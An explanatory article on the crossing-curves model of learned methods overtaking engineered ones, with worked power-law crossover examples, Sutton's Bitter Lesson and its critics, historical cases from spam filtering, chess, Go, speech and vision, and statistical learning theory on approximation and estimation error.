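# Crossing compute-performance curves as a model of when learned methods overtake engineered ones

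## What the crossing-curves model claims

The crossing-curves model is a simple account of a recurring pattern in the history of artificial intelligence. People first build a system for a task, such as recognising speech, by writing down what they know about the task. A rival system that learns the task from examples does worse at first. As computers get faster and data more plentiful, both systems improve, but the learned one improves more and eventually moves ahead. The model represents this as two curves on one graph, each showing how a method's error falls as its resources grow. The learned method overtakes the other where the curves cross. The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known version of this account, in words and historical examples, in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*.

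An *engineered method* is a system in which people wrote the key features, rules or equations. A feature is a property of the input that the system uses, such as whether an email contains a certain word. A *learned method* uses a general training procedure to get most of its features and rules from data or from playing against itself. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a system uses. *Training compute* is used to build the system, and *running compute* is used each time it runs.

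### An everyday case: the spam filter

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) describes trying both engineered and learned filters on his own mail. One hand-written rule, which flagged any message containing "click", caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his good mail. Graham then spent about six months writing software to spot other signs of spam, but the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter filters flagged more legitimate messages.

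Graham's learned filter started from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. It counted how often each word occurred in each set and turned the counts into a probability that a message containing the word was spam. For a new message, it combined the fifteen probabilities furthest from neutral. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no good mail. It also used clues that Graham had not thought of, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red.

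The hand-written rules made quick progress and then stalled for a long time, which fits the model well. But Graham reported the learned filter's results for only one size of mail collection, which is not enough to establish a curve. The rules also stalled because Graham could not think of better ones, not because he lacked compute.

Few real systems are purely engineered or purely learned. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam (2006) describe SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, as a hybrid. Each of its hand-written rules has a weight. The program adds the weights of the rules a message triggers to a weight from a learned component, which works much like Graham's filter, and treats the message as spam if the total passes a threshold. To separate the contributions, Cormack and Lynam ran the rules alone, the learned component alone, and the two together on the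 same 49,086 emails.

"Engineered" and "learned" describe where most of a system's knowledge came from, and a system can contain some of both. Even the rules-only version of Apache SpamAssassin that Cormack and Lynam tested had learned weights. According to the project's wiki, early versions, including that one, set the rules' weights with a genetic algorithm, which searches by keeping and recombining the best candidates so far. Later versions use a perceptron, a very simple neural network. Graham's learned filter contains numbers that he picked by trial and error. He counted words in good mail double, to protect legitimate messages, and gave any word the filter had never seen a spam probability of 0.4.

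### Learning curves and scaling curves

A *learning curve* plots error on new cases against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average over many possible training sets of each size, because any single set may be unusually good or bad. They distinguish it from a training curve, which tracks a system's performance during training. Researchers have studied crossing learning curves since the 1970s, sometimes under the name "scissor effect".

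A *scaling curve* plots error against compute, data or model size, usually with both axes logarithmic. On a logarithmic axis, equal steps multiply the quantity by the same factor, so 1,000 is as far from 10,000 as 10,000 is from 100,000. On ordinary axes, most of the history of computing would fit in a narrow strip at the left edge.

The choice of axes also affects which curves look flat. In the popular version of the crossing picture, which Andrew Ng drew in *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), the horizontal axis is the amount of data. Older algorithms such as logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of features, improve for a while and then plateau. Small neural networks do slightly better, and larger ones better still. The curves are sketches, not based on measurements, and Ng adds in a footnote that the left side of the picture, where data is scarce, is less certain than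 the right. With 20 training examples, he writes, hand-engineering features matters more than the choice of algorithm, but with a million he would favour the neural network.

A plateau in such a plot may be real or may come from the choice of axes. Viering and Loog warn that a linear axis can hide small but worthwhile gains. If a method's error falls by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in data, the method will seem to have stopped improving on linear axes, even though its curve is a straight downward line on logarithmic axes.

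### The formula and the crossover point

The model assumes that each method's error follows a power law with a floor:

error = A·C^(−a) + F

C is compute, measured in multiples of the starting amount, so C = 1 at the start. C^(−a) means 1 divided by C to the power a. The constant A sets the *starting level*. The exponent a is the *slope*, which determines how fast the error falls. F is the *floor*, the error that remains no matter how much compute is added. At the start the error is A + F, or A if there is no floor.

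The slope, a, determines how much more of the resource it takes to reduce the error. Zhao and Ren (2026) show in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that a tenfold increase in the resource multiplies the error above the floor by 10^(−a), so halving that error takes 2^(1/a) times the resource. At a slope of 0.10, one halving takes 1,024 times the compute, and at 0.05 it takes about a million times.

Slopes this small are realistic. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found slopes between 0.07 and 0.35 against training data size for neural networks in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Slopes against compute are smaller because added compute is split between using more data and training a larger model. In Zhao and Ren's formula, if error falls equally fast with data and with model size, the slope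 against compute is half the slope against data.

The *crossover point* is the amount of compute at which the two methods have equal error. With no floors, it is where

A_engineered · C^(−a_engineered) = A_learned · C^(−a_learned)

Dividing both sides by A_engineered and multiplying both by C^(a_learned) gives

C^(a_learned − a_engineered) = A_learned / A_engineered

and therefore

C* = (A_learned / A_engineered)^(1/(a_learned − a_engineered))

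The ratio inside the brackets is the learned method's initial handicap. The gap between the slopes is in the denominator of the exponent, so a small gap puts the crossing at a very large amount of compute. In the first example below, narrowing the gap from 0.05 to 0.04 would multiply the compute at the crossing by 32.

Three examples show what the formula can and cannot produce. In all three, the learned method has error 0.8·C^(−0.1) and the engineered method starts at an error of 0.4.

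In the first, the engineered method has a slope of 0.05 and no floor. The learned method starts with twice the error, but its slope is steeper by 0.05, so the curves cross at 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the starting compute. By then both errors have fallen to 0.2.

In the second example, a floor alone causes the crossing. Both slopes are 0.10, but the engineered method's error is 0.2 + 0.2·C^(−0.1), which can't fall below 0.2. Setting this equal to the learned method's error, 0.8·C^(−0.1), gives C^(−0.1) = 1/3, so the curves cross at 3^10, or about 59,000, times the starting compute, at an error of about 0.27.

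In the third, the engineered method's error is 0.4·C^(−0.1). Both slopes are 0.10 and neither method has a floor. The learned method has twice the engineered method's error at every level of compute, so the curves never cross.

| Compute (multiple of the start) | Learned method | Engineered, slope 0.05 | Engineered, slope 0.10 and floor 0.2 | Engineered, slope 0.10, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
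| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1,024 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 59,049 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The engineered curves in the first two examples are nearly identical at first. Both start at an error of 0.40 and initially fall at the same rate, and after a tenfold increase in compute their errors are 0.357 and 0.359. Yet one is overtaken almost eighteen times sooner than the other. Measuring an engineered method over a short range therefore doesn't show whether it has a shallow slope or a floor.

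Learned methods can have floors too, so a crossing may not be final. Suppose the learned method in the first example still started at 0.8 but had a floor of 0.05. It would overtake the engineered method only at about 3.5 billion times the starting compute, and it would fall behind again at about 95 trillion times, because the engineered method has no floor and keeps improving.

The power law is itself an assumption. Hestness and colleagues describe it as the middle stretch of a longer curve. With very little data a network does no better than guessing, and with a great deal its error stops falling, however much more data is added. A learned method still in the guessing region looks hopeless, but its later slope can't be predicted from its flat curve there. Viering and Loog list fourteen formulas that researchers have fitted to learning curves, and consider the power law only a good candidate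 for neural networks. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) instead uses an S-shaped curve, where the share of problems solved rises slowly with compute, then quickly, then levels off. Two such curves can still cross, but the crossover formula above would not give the crossing point.

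### Four claims that can fail separately

As an explanation of history, the model makes four claims.

1. The learned method starts with the higher error.
2. The learned method has a steeper slope, a lower floor, or both.
3. The engineered curve stays put while resources grow.
4. Growing resources, and not new algorithms, carry the field to the crossover point.

Graham's account raises doubts about the starting order. A filter that learns from saved mail is useless until there is some, whereas the "click" rule works on the first day. But when he tried the statistical approach, it immediately beat six months of rule-writing. Graham thought he had put it off because he was hooked on finding spam features himself. If so, his delay explains the late takeover, and the curves may have crossed long before he tried the statistical approach.

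The algebra does not require the learned method to have the steeper curve. Zhao and Ren analyze a case from chemistry in which the roles are reversed. One model has built into its design the fact that turning or shifting a molecule leaves its internal shape unchanged, while a standard network has to learn this from data. The first model needs more compute, which raises its starting level, but their analysis gives it the steeper slope, so it wins at large budgets. They derived this result from assumptions about the problem rather than measuring it, but it shows that built-in knowledge can help at large budgets as well as small ones. Hestness and colleagues measured slopes and found that better architectures lowered the starting level without changing the slope, but they compared neural networks only with one another. If engineered and learned methods differed in the same way, their curves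 would be parallel, as in the third example.

The claim that the engineered curve stays fixed depends on the difference between *moving along a curve*, which means adding compute or data to an unchanged method, and *shifting a curve*, which means changing the method so that its error is lower at the same compute. People who maintain engineered systems keep changing them. If they halve the engineered method's error at every level of compute in the first example, the crossover point moves from about a million (2^20) times the starting compute to about a trillion (2^40). They can also add a learned component, as SpamAssassin's developers did, which makes it hard to say which of the two original methods is ahead. Shifts can also raise the error. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, so a fixed set of rules gets worse over time.

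New algorithms shift the learned curve too. In the first example, an improvement that cut the learned method's error by about 30% at every level of compute would bring the crossing forward from a million times the starting compute to about a thousand. An improvement that halved the error would bring it forward to the start, with no extra compute. Ng names data and computational scale as two of the biggest drivers of recent progress, but also notes much innovation in the design of networks. This claim is the hardest of the four to check because a takeover in the historical record could have come from either scale or better algorithms. Separating the two requires running the old and new algorithms with the same resources.

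### What goes on the horizontal axis

So far C has stood for compute in general, with both methods getting the same amount. The horizontal axis could be training compute, running compute, data or calendar year. The same two methods can cross at different points depending on the axis, or cross on one axis and not on another.

The clearest demonstration compares two learned methods. Autoregressive language models predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Masked diffusion models fill in tokens hidden at random during training. Earlier studies, which gave the models more fresh text as compute grew, found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much training compute to match autoregressive ones. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, held the amount of text fixed at 25, 50 or 100 million tokens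 and let the models reread it. After one pass through 100 million tokens, the diffusion model had a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 10.65, against 7.07 for the autoregressive model. After much longer training, the order reversed. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes, while the best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 and got worse with further training.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that the compute at the crossover point grew as the amount of distinct text to the power 2.174, so doubling the text multiplied that compute by about 4.5. That exponent comes from a narrow range of small datasets, but *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) also reports that the crossing came later as the distinct text grew from 0.5 to 1.5 billion tokens. With larger amounts, the crossing mostly lay outside the range of the experiments. A crossover point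 in compute therefore means little without the amount of data the methods had. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, similarly plot one simulation against both data and compute, because flexible models need far more of each.

Training and running compute can also rank two methods differently. A hand-written program that searches through thousands of possibilities for every answer needs no training compute but a lot of running compute, while a trained network may be expensive to build and cheap to use. Zhao and Ren add the two costs over a system's lifetime. When two systems are equally good, the one with the higher training cost and the lower cost per use becomes cheaper overall once

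number of uses > extra training cost / saving per use

If training takes an extra 10^18 operations and each use saves 10^9, the break-even point is a billion uses. This is also a crossing, but it depends on how often people use the system.

People usually tell this history by calendar year, which combines the effects of faster chips, larger budgets, more data, new algorithms and years of human work on the rules. Turning a crossover point in compute into a date requires a growth rate. The million-fold increase in the first example is 20 doublings, which take 40 years if compute doubles every two years and 10 years if it doubles every six months. Compute may also grow faster for one method than for the other. In the third example, the curves are parallel and never cross at equal compute, but the learned method matches the engineered one when it has 1,024 times as much compute. If its developers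 use that much more, a chart of results by year will show a crossing.

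## What Sutton's essay says about the two curves

The best-known evidence for the crossing-curves model is Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which contains no graphs. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use growing compute end up beating methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". He attributed this ultimately to the falling cost of compute. Most researchers, he wrote, work as if their compute were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. But far more compute becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

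The first worked example above, with slopes of 0.10 and 0.05, shows how this could mislead a researcher. If compute doubles every two years, it grows about 5.7-fold during a five-year project. The learned method's error falls from 0.80 to 0.67 and the engineered method's from 0.40 to 0.37, so a researcher who compared the two at the end would still pick the engineered one. The curves would cross within ten years only if the slopes differed by at least 0.2, which is large compared with the slopes that Hestness and colleagues measured.

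### Four observations

Sutton bases the lesson on four historical observations: researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems; this always helps in the short term; in the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress"; and breakthroughs eventually come from an opposing approach, which scales up compute through search and learning. Search here means trying many possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves, and keeping the best.

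Sutton's remark that researchers build knowledge into their systems implies nothing about the shape of either curve. His claim that this always helps in the short term matches the model's starting point, where the learned method is behind, but "always" is too strong, because Graham's statistical spam filter beat his rules as soon as he tried it. The engineered method's flat curve comes from Sutton's remark that built-in knowledge plateaus in the long run. The learned method's steeper curve comes from his remark that breakthroughs result from scaling computation, which also explains why the curves cross as compute grows.

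Sutton is more careful about that cause than his essay's reputation suggests. He writes that massive compute helped speech recognition when it became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Finding that means improves the method, which shifts a curve. In Sequoia Capital's August 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said more explicitly that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) separates a "soft" reading of the essay, that compute-heavy approaches have historically beaten knowledge-heavy ones, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need. Sutton's podcast remark rules out the hard reading. His essay is therefore weak evidence that compute alone brought a field to the crossover point.

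### What kind of plateau

The plateau in Sutton's essay could mean that more compute stops improving the engineered method, or that it improves the method only slightly. It could also mean that people stop improving the method because they run out of ideas or move to something else. In that case, a chart of results by year goes flat even if the same program would still do better on a faster machine.

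Sutton doesn't choose between these, but he gives two reasons why built-in knowledge holds a field back. The first is that researchers who spend time on building in knowledge have less time to work on using compute, and they become psychologically committed to their approach. This would delay a crossing even if the engineered curve never flattened, because too few people would be working on the learned method. The second is that human knowledge complicates a method and makes it less suited to using compute. That sounds like a shallower slope, but a complicated program is also harder to keep improving.

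The essay has no measurements that could settle the matter. Sutton reports no error rate at any level of compute, and he doesn't date any crossover. For games, he dates only famous victories over human champions, in 1997 for chess and about 20 years later for Go. One kind of program may have overtaken another long before any program beat a human champion.

In chess, deep search had overtaken selective search by 1983, at least 14 years before the 1997 defeat of Kasparov. The survey *Computer Chess and Search* describes a playoff, some time before 1983, in which Belle, which relied on deep search, convincingly beat Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that used knowledge to select which moves to examine. Cray Blitz, which won the 1983 world championship for chess programs, had also started out discarding some moves in every position, but the time saved was often not worth the risk.

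### Sorting the cases

The essay covers chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Speech contains two separate takeovers, so there are five contests to sort.

| Contest | Losing approach | Winning approach | Learned against engineered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Deep search on special hardware | No, search against knowledge |
| Go | Human knowledge used to avoid search | Search, plus learning from self-play | Partly |
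| Speech, from the 1970s | Knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract | Hidden Markov models | Yes |
| Speech, more recently | Hidden Markov models | Deep learning | Both learn, but the winner has less built in |
| Vision | Edges, geometric shapes and hand-designed features | Deep networks with convolution | Yes, with some design left in |

Chess fits the two-curve model worst. Sutton notes that learning played no big role in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), credit a chess-search chip and massive parallelism, but also a database of grandmaster games and a complex evaluation function, which scored positions by recognising roughly 8,000 patterns, each with its own value. After losing to Kasparov in 1996, the team concentrated on improving this function and left the parallel-search code largely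 alone, although they also revised the chip.

Deep Blue was mostly an engineered system, and its designers expected it to improve with compute. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one of his original goals for its predecessor, Deep Thought, was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Speeding up a machine in this way moves it along its curve by adding compute at run time. The chess case supports the claim that methods able to use more compute win, but it counts against the claim that engineered methods stop gaining from it. The engineering also involved some fitting to data. In *Deep Thought's eval tuning program*, a member of the Deep Thought team describes a program he wrote in 1988 to tune the evaluation function using least squares, a standard way of fitting numbers to data.

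Go is closer to the model. Sutton credits both search and self-play, which Go programs used to learn a value function, an estimate of how well a position will turn out. Search uses running compute and self-play uses training compute, so a single horizontal axis doesn't capture the change. In a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he called the Go program AlphaGo "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon, an earlier backgammon program trained by reinforcement learning, but added that the way it searched was also an innovation. Its successor AlphaZero always beat AlphaGo, and Sutton attributes the gain to learning from experience instead of human knowledge. But as Patel pointed out, the architecture had changed too.

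Speech recognition shows that "learned" is a matter of degree, because the hidden Markov model was first the more learned method and later the less learned one. It treats speech as the output of a chain of unseen states and learns from recordings how likely each state is to produce each sound. In Sutton's account, such models beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and of the vocal tract, and deep learning later produced much better recognisers with even less human knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), agrees that getting rid of explicit phoneme models was critical to the later success.

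Even the learned systems that won kept some hand-built parts. Brooks lists steps that engineers commonly apply before any learning starts: boosting the high frequencies that carry consonants, cutting the sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds, and splitting it into frequency bands. Much of this came from telephone engineers who had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs.

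For vision, Sutton writes that researchers have thrown out the older ideas and that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution, which people built into the networks, applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so the network does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. In this example, a network with a little general knowledge of images beats systems with a lot of specific knowledge. The example does not include a network with no built-in knowledge.

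### Where the human work went

Six days after Sutton published his essay, Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved to designing the network, choosing the training regime and labelling the images. He argued that making a network learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. He also thought the networks of the time had too little built in. One classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would know that stop signs are red, but tens of millions of training images had not taught the network to recognise an object's true colour under changing light.

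Brooks wanted to compare methods by all the resources they use, including people's work and energy. Measured this way, the learned method starts further behind, and some of its apparent gain from compute comes from the work of the people who kept redesigning it. This is a good objection to plotting compute alone, though hand-written systems also take a lot of human work, and Brooks didn't estimate either total. He added that the growth of compute on a single chip was slowing sharply, which would delay a crossing without changing the amount of compute at which it happens. Larger budgets can make up for slower improvement in chips, and Brooks complained that only very large companies could still afford to train many of the networks.

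Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their titles suggest. Sutton wants people to build in only general methods for discovering things, but he accepts convolution. Brooks, in 2025, accepted that it was essential to drop phonemes in speech and edge-finding in vision. They still disagree about which knowledge to keep. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested encoding only knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions but not correct ones. In the model, knowledge that passes this test can lower the starting level without adding a floor, while knowledge that fails it keeps the system from reaching the best answers, however much compute it gets. The commenter also thought it was far from obvious how to tell in advance which knowledge would pass.

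### Choosing cases that ended in victory

Sutton chose the most prominent examples of researchers learning the lesson late, so the compute-heavy approach had already won in every one. These cases show that such takeovers happen, but not how often. Estimating how often would require counting all the tasks where people tried both approaches, including those where the engineered method still leads. Without a predicted crossing date, a defender of the model can also say that the curves for those remaining tasks have not crossed yet.

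Sutton could not have used robot hands as an example. Brooks wrote in 2025 that more than 60 years of work on mathematical and geometrical methods had produced nothing like human dexterity, and that the dominant robot hand was still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. The engineered approach had plateaued, but no learned method had produced general dexterity either, though robots that learned from human demonstrations could fold towels and T-shirts. Brooks expected training on video alone to fail at finer work because video has no information about touch or force. If he is right, that method has a high error floor that more video will not lower.

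Sutton has said that the essay came out of decades of watching people try to build smart systems, and that he gave a talk on the theme a year before publishing it. This makes it less likely that he was generalising from recent successes, but it doesn't make his examples a representative sample. He also told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

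### Whether language models fit the lesson

Large language models are learned methods, but people wrote most of the data they learn from. In the 2025 interview Sutton told Patel that the models are clearly a way of using massive computation and "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and he would count that as another instance of the lesson. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026 he left the question more open, saying "we just have to see whether" an opposing approach will supersede language models (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). By August he was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

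Rogers traces the ambiguity to the essay itself. Sutton wrote about the knowledge of researchers who build systems, but left out the knowledge of the people who write the training text. The omission matters little in chess or Go, where a program can generate endless games using only compute, but training text has to be written by people. Rogers argues that scaling has increased the dependence on handmade knowledge, and compares selecting training data to suit particular benchmarks with the older practice of writing hundreds of rules.

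Sutton thinks language models will plateau because of a limit on data. He told Sequoia Capital that the internet is finite and that the world is massively bigger than everything stored on it. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of training data is 'a big mistake'* (2026) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that developers will have used all public human text, around 300 trillion tokens, sometime between 2026 and 2032. Sutton rejects synthetic data, which is training examples generated by a program, because any simulation is tiny compared with the world. His co-founder Khurram Javed adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good.

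The evidence on synthetic data is less one-sided. The Next Web describes one study in which models got worse when trained repeatedly on their own output, and another in which they did not when the synthetic data was added to human data instead of replacing it. Mathematics and programming are also easier cases, because a computer can check the answers. Sutton and Javed have a stake in the outcome because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build the alternative.

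Nor is it clear that developers must choose between human knowledge and learning from experience. Patel asked why they could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" in practice, because people get locked into it. He called this explanation speculation, and it concerns researchers' habits rather than a limit on what the combined system could do. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask argues for keeping the human start because learning everything from scratch takes far more computation. If human text only lowers the starting level, the combined system saves that computation with no drawback. Sutton's position holds only if the text, or the habits that come with it, also slows later learning.

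His forecast is hard to test because either outcome would support the lesson. If language models keep improving with compute, they count as a method that scales, and if something overtakes them, they count as human knowledge that reached its limit. Sutton has not said at what amount of compute or data he expects language models to be overtaken. He told the MIT audience that he could not yet show large-scale examples of OaK, his proposed design for an agent that learns from experience, mainly because OaK needs a reliable way for networks to keep learning without losing what they already know.

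## Why theory predicts a crossing: approximation and estimation error

Sutton attributed the plateau of engineered methods to researchers' habits and the complexity of their programs. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of prediction from limited data, offers another explanation. A restricted model needs few examples to get close to its best performance, but that performance may be poor. A more flexible model can eventually do better if it has enough examples.

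### Three sources of error

When outcomes are partly random, even the best possible predictor makes errors. A method's *excess error* is its error minus the best possible predictor's error.

A learning method picks one model from a family, such as all weighted sums of ten particular features. The best model in the family may still be worse than the best possible predictor, and the difference is the *approximation error*. The method may also miss the family's best model, because chance patterns in a limited set of examples make another one look better. The extra error from this is the *estimation error*. So

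excess error = approximation error + estimation error

More examples reduce the estimation error but leave the approximation error unchanged. The learning curve for a fixed family therefore levels off at the sum of the approximation error and the unavoidable error, which is the floor F in the model's formula. A larger family has a lower approximation error but, in the classical theory, a higher estimation error. Engineers who write the features themselves are choosing a small family, and more data will not make up for anything important they leave out.

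Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, add a third part, the *optimization error*. Training is a search for the model that best fits the examples, but it usually stops before finding that model. The optimization error is the extra error from stopping early.

They therefore distinguish two kinds of learning problem. In a small-scale problem, the examples run out first. The program has time to search thoroughly, so the optimization error can be negligible, leaving only the approximation and estimation errors. In a large-scale problem, computing time runs out first. A rougher search may then give better predictions, because it lets the program process more examples in the time it has. Faster computers help a great deal with large-scale problems, but with small-scale problems they can remove only the optimization error, which is already small.

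Bottou and Bousquet also show that the training algorithm can change how fast error falls with computing time. Gradient descent goes through all the examples before each adjustment to the model, while stochastic gradient descent adjusts it after each example. In the least favourable case they consider, cutting the excess error to a tenth raises their bound on training time more than 100-fold for gradient descent, but only tenfold for stochastic gradient descent. A new algorithm can therefore make the curve of error against compute steeper as well as lower.

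These results come from upper bounds and assume a training problem with a single best solution, which neural networks generally don't have. Bottou and Bousquet also keep the family of models fixed and set the approximation error aside, partly to avoid the "thorny issue of feature selection". Their analysis therefore leaves out the main difference between engineered and learned methods.

### Deriving the crossing

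Linear regression is simple enough to show the whole argument. The outcome is a weighted sum of features plus random noise with variance s². Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the squared error on the training examples. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) shows that with d weights and n examples, the estimation error is about d·s²/n when n is much larger than d, so each extra weight adds about s²/n.

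Suppose the engineered model uses d_e features and has an approximation error, or bias, of b. The flexible model uses d_l features, including all those that matter, so it has no bias. Their excess errors are about

engineered: b + d_e·s²/n

flexible: d_l·s²/n

Setting these equal and solving for n gives the crossover point:

n* = s²(d_l − d_e)/b

With s² = 1, d_e = 10, d_l = 1,000 and b = 0.1, this comes to 990/0.1 = 9,900 examples. If the features are independent and each has a variance of 1, leaving one out adds the square of its weight to the bias, so omitting a single feature with a weight of about 0.32 produces a bias of 0.1. When the curves cross, more data would barely improve the engineered model, because its excess error is 0.101 and all but 0.001 of that is bias.

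The flexible model needs so many examples because it estimates 1,000 weights, even if only ten features matter. A sparsity penalty reduces the number of examples needed. The best-known version, the Lasso, penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Thompson and colleagues note that the estimation error then grows with the number of relevant features times the logarithm of the total number of features. With ten relevant features, 10·ln(1,000), or about 69, replaces 1,000 in the formula, and the crossing comes at (69 − 10)/0.1, or about 590 examples.

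This table shows the excess errors. For the flexible model, the exact formula is s²d/(n − d − 1), Mourtada's result for normally distributed features.

| Examples | Engineered | Flexible, approximate | Flexible, exact | Flexible with sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | no unique fit | no unique fit | 0.69 |
| 590 | 0.117 | no unique fit | no unique fit | 0.117 |
| 2,000 | 0.105 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.035 |
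| 9,900 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0007 |

All the approximate figures assume a large n. At 2,000 examples, only twice the number of weights, the flexible model's true error is double what the simple formula gives. Using the exact formula moves the crossing from 9,900 to about 10,900 examples. The figure of 69 is rougher because it leaves out a constant. Guo, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) derived that constant in *A note on the minimax risk of sparse linear regression*, for independent, normally distributed features when only a small share of them matter. The lowest worst-case error is about 2s²(k/n)·ln(p/k), where k is the number of relevant features and p the total. This changes 69 to 92 and moves the crossing to about 820 examples.

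Both estimation errors fall in proportion to 1/n, so the crossing comes from the engineered model's floor alone, as in the earlier example with equal slopes and one floor. The location of the crossing is very sensitive to that floor. If better features cut the bias to 0.01, the crossing moves from 9,900 to 99,000 examples.

The sparsity penalty brings the crossing forward about seventeenfold with no extra data, so it shifts the learned curve instead of moving the method along it. It also builds in knowledge, because the designer assumes that few features matter, without having to know which ones. If hundreds of features each matter a little, k is large and most of the advantage disappears.

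### Naive Bayes against logistic regression

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, made a similar argument about two methods for sorting cases into classes, naive Bayes and logistic regression. Naive Bayes counts how often each feature occurs in each class, much as Graham's spam filter did with words, and assumes that the features are independent within a class. Logistic regression doesn't assume this and fits all its weights together. Both classify by a weighted sum of the features, so the models they produce belong to the same family.

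With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the best weighted sum for separating the classes. Naive Bayes can at most equal it, and usually does worse because real features are rarely independent. But with d features, naive Bayes gets close to its own limit after a number of examples proportional to log d, while logistic regression needs a number proportional to d. Going from a thousand features to a million therefore roughly doubles the number of examples naive Bayes needs, but multiplies the number logistic regression needs by about a thousand.

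The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each frequency separately. The chance that one estimate is wrong by more than some tolerance falls exponentially as examples accumulate. With d yes-or-no features and two classes, there are 2d frequencies to estimate, so the chance that at least one estimate is wrong by that much is at most 2d times as high. The exponential fall offsets the factor of 2d after a number of examples proportional to log d.

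Naive Bayes adds up d terms, so even when the estimated frequencies are accurate, their small errors can add up to a wrong prediction. Ng and Jordan therefore need a further condition, that a fixed fraction of the features carries information about the class. If the total score also doesn't vary too much from case to case, it tends to be far from the dividing line between the classes, and small errors in the terms rarely push it across. The condition fails if only ten features matter however many there are, as in the regression example.

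Their proof for logistic regression assumes that the program directly minimises the number of misclassified examples, which is impractical. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved the same contrast between log d and d for the smoother measure of error that programs minimise in practice, and for more than two classes.

The result supports the crossing-curves model only indirectly, because naive Bayes also learns its weights from data. It shows that a strong assumption can greatly reduce the data a method needs at first but make it less accurate once data is plentiful. Ng and Jordan's experiments mostly matched this pattern, though in a few cases, mainly on small datasets, logistic regression never caught up with naive Bayes.

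### When the curves never cross

If the engineers' knowledge is correct and complete, b is zero and the curves never cross. The engineered model's error is 10/n and the flexible model's is 1,000/n. The curves are parallel, as in the earlier example without floors, but here they are a hundredfold apart. The absolute gap still shrinks as n grows. At a million examples the errors are 0.00001 and 0.001, and for many purposes nobody would notice the difference.

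Ng and Jordan describe a case of this kind, which the statistician Bradley Efron analysed in 1975. Efron compared logistic regression with a method that assumes the features in each class follow a normal distribution, using only data for which this was true. On such data both methods approach the same limit, but the second gets there with somewhat less data. The saving was modest, partly because the second method also had to estimate how every pair of features varies together, and correct knowledge saves data only if it reduces the number of things a method has to estimate.

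The flexible method may also be biased, for example because its inputs lack necessary information. The denominator of the crossover formula is then the engineered method's bias minus the flexible method's. If the flexible method has both a larger bias and more weights to estimate, the engineered method stays ahead however much data there is.

The theory therefore predicts a crossing only if the engineers left something out. That is plausible for speech or vision, where nobody can write down everything that matters, and less so for a task governed by a few well-understood equations. The theory doesn't determine how large b is for any given system, and a very small b is hard to distinguish from zero. With b = 0.0001, the crossing in the example comes at 9.9 million examples.

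### How far real curves follow the theory

The classical link between the size of a family and its estimation error does not hold for modern neural networks. Thompson and colleagues cite NoisyStudent, an image recogniser with 480 million parameters and 1.2 million training images. When a network has more parameters than training examples, many different parameter settings fit the examples perfectly, and the formula d·s²/n no longer applies.

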